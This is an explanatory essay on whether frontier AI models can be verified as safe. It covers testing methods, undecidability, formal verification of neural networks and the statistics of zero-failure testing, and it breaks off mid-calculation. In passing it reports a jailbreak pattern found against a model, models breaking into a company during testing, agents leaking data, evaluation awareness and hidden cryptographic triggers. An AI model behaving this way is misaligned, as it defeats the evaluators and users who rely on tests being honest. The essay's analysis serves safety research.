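# Can an AI model be verified as safe? Limits of knowledge and limits of incentive

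## What would verifying a model as safe mean, and what do the two explanations claim?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They are large neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, code and images. They can write software, answer questions in most sciences and, when connected to email or a web browser, do multi-step office work with little supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best existing systems across a wide range of benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed scoring rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known frontier models.

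Developers test frontier AI models before release, and governments and independent groups test some of them too, but no existing test can establish that a frontier model is safe. One common explanation, the epistemic one, is that nobody knows, at least not yet, what such a test would have to show. The other, the incentive explanation, is that developers and governments are unwilling to provide the money, time, access or openness needed for testing that would settle the matter. If the problem is mainly a lack of knowledge, forcing companies to open up to outside scrutiny will produce a lot of documentation but only a little more certainty. But if incentives are the main problem, companies can keep avoiding the necessary testing while everyone waits for the science to mature.

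### How developers test a model before release

Many large developers now publish safety frameworks under which they test models in two stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers first check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of skill at which it could help cause serious harm. If it has, they add protections, test how well they work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

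*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British AI Security Institute published before it took that name in February 2025, lists the main techniques for testing models. Testers can give the model sets of questions and have another model mark the answers automatically. They can also set agent tasks, which give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer. In red teaming, experts try to draw out bad behaviour or get round the model's protections. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The automated tests take a few days to run, and full expert red teaming can take several weeks.

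Nearly all of this testing measures proxies for the harm itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nobody tests for biological risk by carrying out an attack, so testers check things like whether the model gives accurate laboratory instructions. Outsiders do part of the work. In November 2025, OpenAI described independent evaluations of particular risks, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks.

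An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its protections prevent. Distinguishing between these three kinds of test is helpful.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do when the tester pushes it to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Testers use prompting, tools and training to get the model to try, which is called *elicitation*. If elicitation is weak, a capable model gets a low score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the AI Security Institute on simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) improved performance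 by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest budget, so the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

A *propensity evaluation* tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A model may be able to forge a document but never do so unasked. Testers typically stage a situation in which the model could gain by misbehaving, and watch what it does. This is probably the least settled kind of test, and the playbook sets it aside in a footnote as needing more work.

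A *safeguard evaluation* tests whether a model's refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors withstand attack. The tester plays the attacker, so the result depends on the tester's skill. When the institute's red team attacked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, it found a single pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied.

If a model cannot do a dangerous thing at all, its propensities and safeguards hardly matter, but it is getting harder to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped to guide, notes that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025, and that their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Verification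 then depends more on testing propensities and safeguards, where a pass is harder to interpret.

### The parts of a safety claim

The question "Is this model safe?" can't be answered without knowing how the model will be used. Safety engineers in older industries judge a product in its setting. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work. *AI safety is not a model property* makes the same point against AI developers, comparing a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

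A *safety claim* therefore has to state that a given system, in a given use and against given threats, will cause a particular harm no more often than a specified rate.

The system is the model together with its tools, instructions and filters, since the same model without its filters is a different system to test. The use includes what the developer does with the model in-house. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. A claim about released products would not have covered that. The threat might be an honest mistake, an expert attacker, or the model's own pursuit of some other goal. If any of these changes, the old evidence may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as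 the company adjusts the model or its users change their habits.

The acceptable failure rate is the part of a safety claim that people most often leave out. In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. How low the failure rate should be is partly a question of values, so two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to release a model.

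A *definitive test* would be a procedure whose result settles a safety claim for any competent and impartial observer. The result must be relevant to the claim, and the observer must be able to trust it. A developer could know that its model met some safety claim and still have no definitive test, if everyone else had to take its word for it.

Testing an AI model for safety is usually compared to crash-testing a car. In *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024), Jones, then a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that an equivalent test exists for a narrow system, such as one that reads chest X-rays, but not for a general model. A general model does thousands of things for people its developers have never met, and the developers cannot explain why it produces the outputs it does.

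### An office agent and 10,000 tests

Suppose an accountancy firm gives an AI agent access to its email, calendar and client files, and tells it never to disclose client records to anyone outside the firm. The firm runs 10,000 test tasks, and the agent discloses no records. The firm might now make at least four claims, which need quite different evidence.

*The testers saw no failure.* This is a report about the past. An honest log is enough to support it.

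*The agent passed the suite* is a different claim, because an agent passes a test only if it had a real chance to fail and the scorer could have noticed. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea handled this problem. They gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as bringing a new employee on board or handling a refund, with sensitive data in the files around them. Checking whether an agent kept someone's health information out of an email makes sense only if the agent sent the email. An agent that broke down halfway would leak nothing and could look very safe, so the researchers marked such checks as not applicable, left them out of the safety score and counted them separately. None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios, and agents that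 finished a job had often looked at or passed on information they should have left alone. If the accountancy firm's agent gave up before opening a client file in 4,000 of its 10,000 tests, the firm has effectively run only 6,000 tests.

The claim that *failure will be rare in use* becomes a safety claim once the firm names a rate and a threat. It is a prediction about tasks nobody has written yet. Statistics can partly support it, since a long run without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate if the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones. But real clients make odd requests, and a fraudster will eventually pose as a client. The agent may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested; Baek and colleagues found some "simulation-aware behavior" in their own records.

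Verifying a model as safe could mean showing that *failure is impossible*, whatever email anyone could ever send. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) uses the language of logic to describe a safety property as a claim that a bad thing never happens. One failure refutes such a claim, but no number of passed tests can establish it, so verification would need a proof. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the practical point in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

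A test that finds no failures does not establish that failures are rare. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) tell policymakers to ask what the testers tested and whether it matches the claim. Their example is a respected science benchmark that people often use to support inflated claims about reasoning. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks may still be high when a red team finds none, because bugs often escape notice, particularly when the team has limited access or resources.

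### The epistemic explanation

According to the epistemic explanation, testers could not verify a model as safe even if a fully cooperative developer gave them the model, the training records and all the computing power they could use, with no deadline. They would not know which observations would be enough to show whether it is safe. This view has two versions, which lead to different expectations about the future.

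One explanation holds that there is a *limit in principle*, a barrier to knowledge that no budget or method could remove. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) calls the limits of verification "not merely practical, but fundamental". *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that misbehaves only under some hidden condition, which a fraction ε of the testers' questions meet. The testers ask m questions and see only the answers. The paper proves that if m × ε is around one or less, their estimate of the risk can be badly wrong, even if they choose each question in the light of earlier answers. This matters in practice because real users constantly end up in situations that the tests barely sampled. But part of this limit depends on budget and access, since testers can pay to ask more questions, and the paper treats testers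 who can look inside the model separately. A purer example of a limit in principle is a model whose trigger is hidden by cryptography, because no tester with realistic computing power could find the trigger from the outside.

The other version attributes the barrier to *immature science*. Better methods could remove it, but they do not exist yet. The AI Security Institute took this view in its early post, judging the science "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) found that red teaming and case-by-case audits "fall woefully short" of systematic assessment. In September 2026, *AI assessors says current science hasn't caught up to the safety measures* (Huo and Inskeep) reported that some evaluators were still warning that the science lagged behind what people were calling for. Companies told Jones and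 his co-authors that they would love regulators to say which evaluations they wanted. This may be the best evidence that willingness to pay is not the whole problem, since a company willing to pay still has to know which evaluations to buy.

### The incentive explanation

In its strongest form, the incentive explanation is that nobody can justifiably call a definitive test out of reach, because nobody has paid for a serious attempt at one. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) make the same complaint in the title of *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*.

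The unwillingness takes several forms, the most obvious being unwillingness to spend money. Axios reports that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. Such flaws sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and the company would have had to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks. The AI Security Institute estimated early on that a few days is enough for automated tests, which it rated low on accuracy and confidence. Axios also describes testers sharing a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it.

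Disclosure is a separate matter, because a thorough test is of little use to outsiders who never learn the results. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows the exact conditions under which a developer ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Even when outsiders get a closer look, the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what is published.

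The last form is a reluctance to learn bad news at all. Under voluntary testing, Jones writes, the company that volunteers has its faults exposed, while rivals that probably have the same faults appear safer. Brundage and colleagues also describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. Outside testers feel similar pressure from the companies. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios, "You have to stay on their good side."

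The incentive explanation has to account for the steps governments have already taken. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions that have followed Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. But the American pre-release testing arrangements it describes are all voluntary, so developers still decide how much to show.

### How the two fit together, and how to tell them apart

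Many people who study the problem hold both views at once. Section 3.1 of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists ten technical and institutional difficulties in four categories. The first category, gaps in scientific understanding, includes what Bengio and colleagues call the *evaluation gap*, the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it performs in the world. They apply the term to both capabilities and propensities. The second category, information asymmetries, corresponds roughly to access and disclosure in the incentive explanation. The third is market failures, where a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. The fourth, institutional design and coordination, fits neither explanation neatly, because legislation takes years while models improve month by month, whatever anyone's motives.

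Policymakers face an *evidence dilemma*. If they act on thin evidence, they may entrench useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for better evidence, they leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues do not rank the causes, but they say the information asymmetries would remain even if researchers closed the scientific gaps.

The two causes also reinforce each other. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluation organisation, explains that a primary way to detect it is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Testers can read this only if the developer lets them, so a developer that refuses access also limits what testers can learn. Gaps in knowledge presumably weaken incentives too, since it is hard to argue that a company should pay for another month of testing when nobody can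 say what that month would prove.

The two explanations differ most clearly on whether a definitive test would exist if money, time and access were ample. Someone who holds the incentive explanation thinks it would, while someone who believes in a limit in principle thinks it never could. On a third view, the science is immature, and a test that is impossible today might be possible after ten years of well-funded research. That view leaves room to blame incentives for the research not having been done yet. It therefore helps to ask the question about both today's methods and the methods that a serious research programme might produce.

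The answer also depends on which claim the test is meant to settle. With ample access, outsiders could read the logs and check the scoring to settle whether the accountancy firm's agent passed its test suite. No amount of further testing would show that the agent can never leak a record. The two explanations compete over a third claim, that leaks will be rare in use, which is also the one the firm's clients care about.

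## Can a model's safety be proved mathematically?

A proof that the accountancy firm's agent never discloses a client record would cover every email anyone could send it, which no number of successful tests can do. Engineers already have similar proofs for some operating-system software. But some writers on AI risk argue that such proofs are mathematically impossible for AI, usually citing Rice's theorem, a result from 1951.

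### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University. It concerns *semantic* properties, which describe what a program does when it runs. "This program never sends a client record to an outsider" is a semantic property, while "this program is under 1,000 lines long" is not. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program has the property.

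The proof builds on the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the output is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about that program either way, so no such checker can exist.

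Now suppose a company sells a safety checker that always answers correctly whether a program will ever leak a client record. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program T that does two things in order:

1. run A on i in a sealed simulation and throw away the result;
2. email a client record to a stranger.

T leaks if A halts on i, and otherwise never reaches the second step. Running the safety checker on T would therefore reveal whether A halts on i. No algorithm can determine that for every A and i, so the safety checker can't exist. The argument also works with any other harmful act in the second step. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI alignment, which it treats as a system's outputs always satisfying a "judge" function.

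The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program, but it doesn't show that AI safety is unverifiable. A checker can still return "safe" when it finds a proof and "unknown" otherwise, and a cautious firm could refuse to deploy anything rated "unknown". Compilers for many programming languages already work this way, rejecting some harmless programs to exclude a whole class of errors. Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provably safe AI, makes a similar point about the halting problem in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that engineers don't need to verify software in general, because they can design their own systems to be verifiable.

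The theorem also has little bearing on any one model, because undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions, and whether a particular model ever leaks a record is a single question.

### A single model is finite, but far too big to check

A deployed language model has fixed weights (the numbers set during training), a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length. It does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and its operator caps the number of tokens. So a single call to the model always halts, and somebody with unlimited time could try every input to find out whether the model ever produces a forbidden output. If the model picks its words partly at random, they could also check every possible choice. Melo and colleagues accept this for ordinary neural networks, calling the question "decidable, though intractable" because an input of L bits has 2^L possible values.

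"Intractable" is putting it mildly. Take an input of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words of English, from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible inputs is

(10^5)^1000 = 10^5000.

If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had tested 10^24 inputs a second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^17 seconds ago, they would together have tested around 10^122 inputs, a negligible fraction of the total. An agent that reads a whole inbox takes in far more than 1,000 tokens, so it has even more possible inputs.

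Because a model is finite, Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof of its safety, but checking all 10^5000 cases one by one is infeasible. But mathematicians often prove things about sets too large to list. They can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without checking every pair, because every even number is twice some whole number. A safety proof would similarly depend on whether a trained network has structure that the proof could use, and neither Rice's theorem nor the number of cases settles that question.

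### Systems that always halt

Since the theorem shows that nobody can check arbitrary systems, Melo and colleagues want developers to build only from components that provably have the desired property, and to combine them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way would be provably aligned, and there are infinitely many such systems, so the restriction need not be severe.

Their simplest design puts a filter on a model. A judge function takes the input and the output and returns true or false. The system releases the output if the judge returns true, and otherwise sends a stock reply that the judge is known to accept. Everything the system sends therefore passes the judge's check, whatever the model does.

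The filter works only if the model always finishes, because the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. But an agent may never finish, because it calls a model repeatedly until a stopping condition is met, and that may never happen. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a global step counter, a mechanism inside the model that drives it towards a final state, or a penalty for elapsed time that eventually outweighs any reward for continuing.

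Halting is easy to guarantee but does little to make an agent safe. The accountancy firm could stop its agent after an hour, but the agent could leak every record in the first minute. Melo and colleagues concede that halting does not make a system aligned. It makes alignment decidable, and deciding it may still require checking 2^L inputs. The filter can also fail if the judge checks one output at a time, because an agent could send a client's accounts to an outsider in twenty harmless-looking fragments and the judge might approve them all. A judge that checked the whole history would catch this, but it would be harder to write. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge function, and their design arguably moves most of the safety problem into that definition.

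### What researchers can prove about neural networks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise specification. For a neural network, this usually means determining whether the output satisfies a given condition for every input in a given region.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential method for verifying networks built from ReLUs, units that turn negative numbers into zero and leave all others unchanged. One of the paper's examples is a tiny network whose output always equals its input. A network like this can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If x is positive or zero, the first term is x and the second is zero, so the output is x. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the second is −x, so the output is also x. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do.

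Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases. Within any one case, the network is a set of linear equations, which a standard method called simplex solves quickly. But 300 ReLUs allow up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Katz and colleagues therefore avoid splitting into cases for as long as they can. Their algorithm lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one by one, and splits only on units that keep needing repair. They often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, they could repair the rest without further splitting.

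They tried this on 45 prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs, such as speed and direction, and 300 hidden units (ReLUs), whereas earlier tools had handled 10 to 20. They proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, under stated conditions. They also found a flaw in one network, whose advice for a particular input disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. Even at this size, some proofs took a lot of computing. One property took about 110 hours to check across 41 networks, and the checks on the other four timed out.

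Katz and colleagues also prove that finding a violation is *NP-complete*. A suspected violation is easy to check by running the input through the network, but finding one is as hard as 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of constraints. Any 3-SAT problem can be translated into a network and a property that some input violates exactly when the problem has a solution. A fast method that worked for every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem fast, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This result concerns the worst case, and many individual networks may be much easier to verify.

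Some other hardness results rest on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Neither the NP-completeness result nor Rice's theorem depends on it. Whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms (the P versus NP question) is still open. Better 3-SAT algorithms might eventually help verification tools, but an algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be far too slow for a network with billions of weights.

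The tools have improved a lot since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes eight teams competing on 25 sets of problems. Since 2022, the competition's problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, compared with roughly 13,000 in the aircraft networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) uses methods for spreading a network over many processors that developers also use to train large language models.

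But the largest openly released language models have around a trillion weights, and the proofs for big image networks typically cover only small changes to the pixels of one picture. As of October 2026, according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), verification of large language models still relied mainly on "empirical probing and testing". That paper connects transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to a simpler kind of mathematical machine, and gives a statistical test of whether two such machines produce the same distribution of outputs. This might help show that a model hasn't changed, but showing that the model is safe would take much more.

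### A proof needs a definition of harm

Even a perfect verification tool needs a statement to prove. For the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues could write that statement as inequalities over five numbers. But their theorems covered only the networks' advice, and they left it to future work to verify that an aircraft following that advice would avoid a collision.

Even the accountancy firm's rule, "never disclose client records to anyone outside the firm", is hard to state formally. One formal version bans any message to an outside address that contains text from a client file. This would stop the agent from sending a client her own tax return, but would let it tell a stranger in its own words that her income has halved. The firm can add exceptions and prohibitions, but it then has to decide what counts as disclosure, and whether a paraphrase counts depends on what the reader already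 knows.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a harder case, a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world, so the proof needs a detailed model of the world as well as a definition of harm. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. A measurable proxy for harm may track real harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, and better mathematics would not resolve this.

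This problem would remain even with unlimited computing power, but it isn't a proven limit on what anyone can know in principle. Engineers routinely write adequate specifications for narrow systems.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods they call *guaranteed safe AI*. Each method has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

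Each part comes in grades. On the eleven-level scale for verifiers, the lowest level gives no quantitative guarantee, ordinary testing is a little higher, and the highest level is a proof short enough for people to read and check. The guarantee can be a probability, such as "the chance of a blackout is below one in a million per year", and it can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, that bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so even a small error rate greatly weakens the guarantee over long tasks.

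In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that such guarantees will not cover the threats people worry about most, at least in the near term. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even flawless code would leave about 80% of the risk.

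Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson notes that in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what the proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson adds that for misinformation, the modeller wouldn't even know whose mind to model, since a user can post a chatbot's answer anywhere.

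Defenders of the programme reply that a proof doesn't need this much precision. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. Similarly, one might show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell, without simulating a body. This cautious check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Agustín Martínez Suñé adds that the programme never promised a failure rate of zero, because its specifications can be probabilistic.

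The reply about precision is a good one for machines, and the point about probabilities seems right. The virus example is less convincing. Dickson had already mentioned that a DNA sequence could also cause harm if inserted directly into a person's cells, and a check on how viruses enter cells would miss this. A cautious model has to cover every route to harm, including routes nobody has thought of. People are even harder to model than viruses. A critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a cautious but sound model of human psychology. A model loose enough to be sound might well permit everything or forbid everything.

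Dalrymple and colleagues also argue for optimism on more general grounds. If an AI is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, then accurate enough models of the world must be possible. But a defender needs a more complete model than an attacker does, because the defender has to know about every weakness and the attacker only one.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dickson expects formal methods to keep improving cars, drones and critical software. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and secure hardware, but concedes that it is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain to specify safety in. So even the defenders of guaranteed safe AI don't offer a proof for a general-purpose assistant, which is the kind of system most people have in mind when they ask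 whether a model is safe.

### What AI-written proofs change

Much of this debate took place before AI systems could write long, difficult proofs. In a 2024 comment, Omohundro cited a forecast that they would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Dickson expected major AI help with formal verification to come only with superintelligence, if at all. He accepted that AI would be good at writing proofs, but thought the main difficulty was the modelling and specification that come first.

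AI-written proofs reduce the human work needed for verification, perhaps dramatically. A US defence research programme called HACMS showed that formally verified software could hold up against sustained attack on real machines, including a manned helicopter, but people had to do the proofs laboriously by hand. An AI can now do much of this work, and nobody has to trust the AI, because a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. The checker can be a few hundred lines of code, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. A regulator and a rival company could run the same check and get the same answer. Red-team reports don't offer this reproducibility, which is a large part of what a definitive test would need.

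The difficulty then shifts to the statement of the theorem. In *Safeguarded AI*, the updated plan for a British government research programme on these methods, Ammann (2026) writes that as proving scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Suppose an AI gives the accountancy firm a flawless 5,000-page proof that no outgoing message contains text from a client file. The partners can skip the proof, but they still have to read the one-line theorem, and one of them has to notice that it doesn't mention paraphrases. AI can help by suggesting counterexamples, but somebody still has to decide whether each one counts as a leak.

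A better prover also can't prove something false. Red teams keep finding inputs that get round the protections of leading models, so the claim that no input ever produces forbidden content is false for those models. And some true claims may have no short proof. One bad input proves that a network is unsafe, but as far as anyone knows, a proof that it is safe could be too long for any prover to write down. Ammann grants that finding a conventional proof that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps it stable may be intractable. Her programme aims instead to train *neural certificates*, compact mathematical objects whose existence implies the desired property and which are much easier to check than to find.

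Another approach is to replace the network with ordinary computer code that can be proved correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes an automated tool that extracted the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers and expressed it as code. That code could then be proved to add any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. Addition has a short algorithm and an exact definition, but nobody knows whether a task like writing a tactful reply to an anxious client has either.

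Proofs about the software around a model are probably more useful for now. The firm could put its agent behind a mail gateway, a small conventional program, and prove that the gateway releases a client's file only to the address on that client's record. The proof would hold however the agent behaved, which matters because, in cryptographic theory, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find. The gateway can't judge free text, though, so the firm would have to choose between blocking it and accepting some risk.

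The British programme has moved in this direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to fund a separate team to develop specialised AI for the work. The programme redirected the £18 million it had set aside for this to general tools for proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Ammann gives a second reason for the change. The programme had hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers", but such agreement had become less likely to come in time. That obstacle is a matter of incentives and coordination rather than a mathematical limit.

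Dickson points out that a customer who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot tell whether it describes the system they are using. Checking would require access to the hardware and source code, which he doubts the leading companies would allow. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system without revealing its secrets. Ammann still lists this among the programme's open problems, so for now a developer that wanted to publish a convincing proof about its model would have to give outsiders more access than most developers do.

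The firm's clients mainly care whether leaks will be rare in use. Proving how often the agent will leak records would also require a mathematical description of the emails it will receive, including those from fraudsters, and nobody has one. Instead, people usually estimate the rate from a sample of realistic tasks.

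## How many clean tests would show that a model is safe?

Suppose the accountancy firm draws its test tasks at random from the work the agent will do, and the agent leaks nothing in any of them. Basic probability gives the lowest leak rate the firm can then claim, and from that the number of tests a given safety claim would need.

### The zero-failure bound

Say the agent leaks on a fraction p of tasks, and each task is an independent trial. The agent gets through one task cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out a value of p once that probability falls to 5%, so they set

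(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is very close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p.

To claim that the agent leaks on fewer than 1 task in 10,000, the firm therefore needs about 30,000 clean tests. The 10,000 it ran support only the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300. If the agent gave up early in 4,000 of them, the remaining 6,000 support only a limit of 1 in 2,000.

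Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, a set of tests this size would come out clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent is that safe, because that also depends on how likely it was before the tests. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 4.6/p tests, and tolerating one leak at 95% confidence takes about 4.7/p. Lowering p has a larger effect, because the number of tests is proportional to 1/p.

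### What the tests would cost

Assume a chat costs $0.10 to run and grade, and a long agent task costs $100. These are round numbers, and the totals scale with them.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Chats at $0.10 | Agent tasks at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $3,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $300,000 | $300 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $300 million | $300 billion |

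Most companies that sell AI products could pay $3,000 or $300,000, and any frontier developer could pay $3 million. Testing that costs $300 million would support either a one-in-a-billion claim about chats or a one-in-a-million claim about agent tasks. A leading developer or a government could afford that for an important model, though probably not for every update. The $300 billion in the last cell is unaffordable.

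Even the affordable tests in the table are small compared with the number of times people use these models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. A model with a billion users who each send three messages a day would receive 3 billion messages daily, as many as the largest test in the table contains. At that volume, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures a day, a rate of 1 in a million would mean 3,000, and a rate of 1 in a billion would mean three. These counts are upper limits, and the true number could be zero.

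More generally, after n clean tests, N uses could still produce up to about 3N/n failures. To bring the expected number below one, the developer needs three times as many tests as uses. For a year of the traffic above, that is about 3.3 trillion chats, or $330 billion at ten cents each. Whether this matters depends on the harm, since three rude answers a day are tolerable but three usable recipes for a pathogen are not.

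### Results from aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this arithmetic long before language models existed. Civil aircraft may have to meet a limit of 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even this limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

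In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. A system that good fails about once in 10^10 hours. Testers who ran one copy until it failed would wait 1.14 million years on average, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

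They did allow for an exception. If a system receives only one input a month in real use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 16 days. This didn't help much with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. Language models are closer to the exception because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, so the obstacle is more often money than time.

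Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the observer's side. Take someone who starts with no view about how reliable a program is and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. They show that this person should put the chance of another t clean hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

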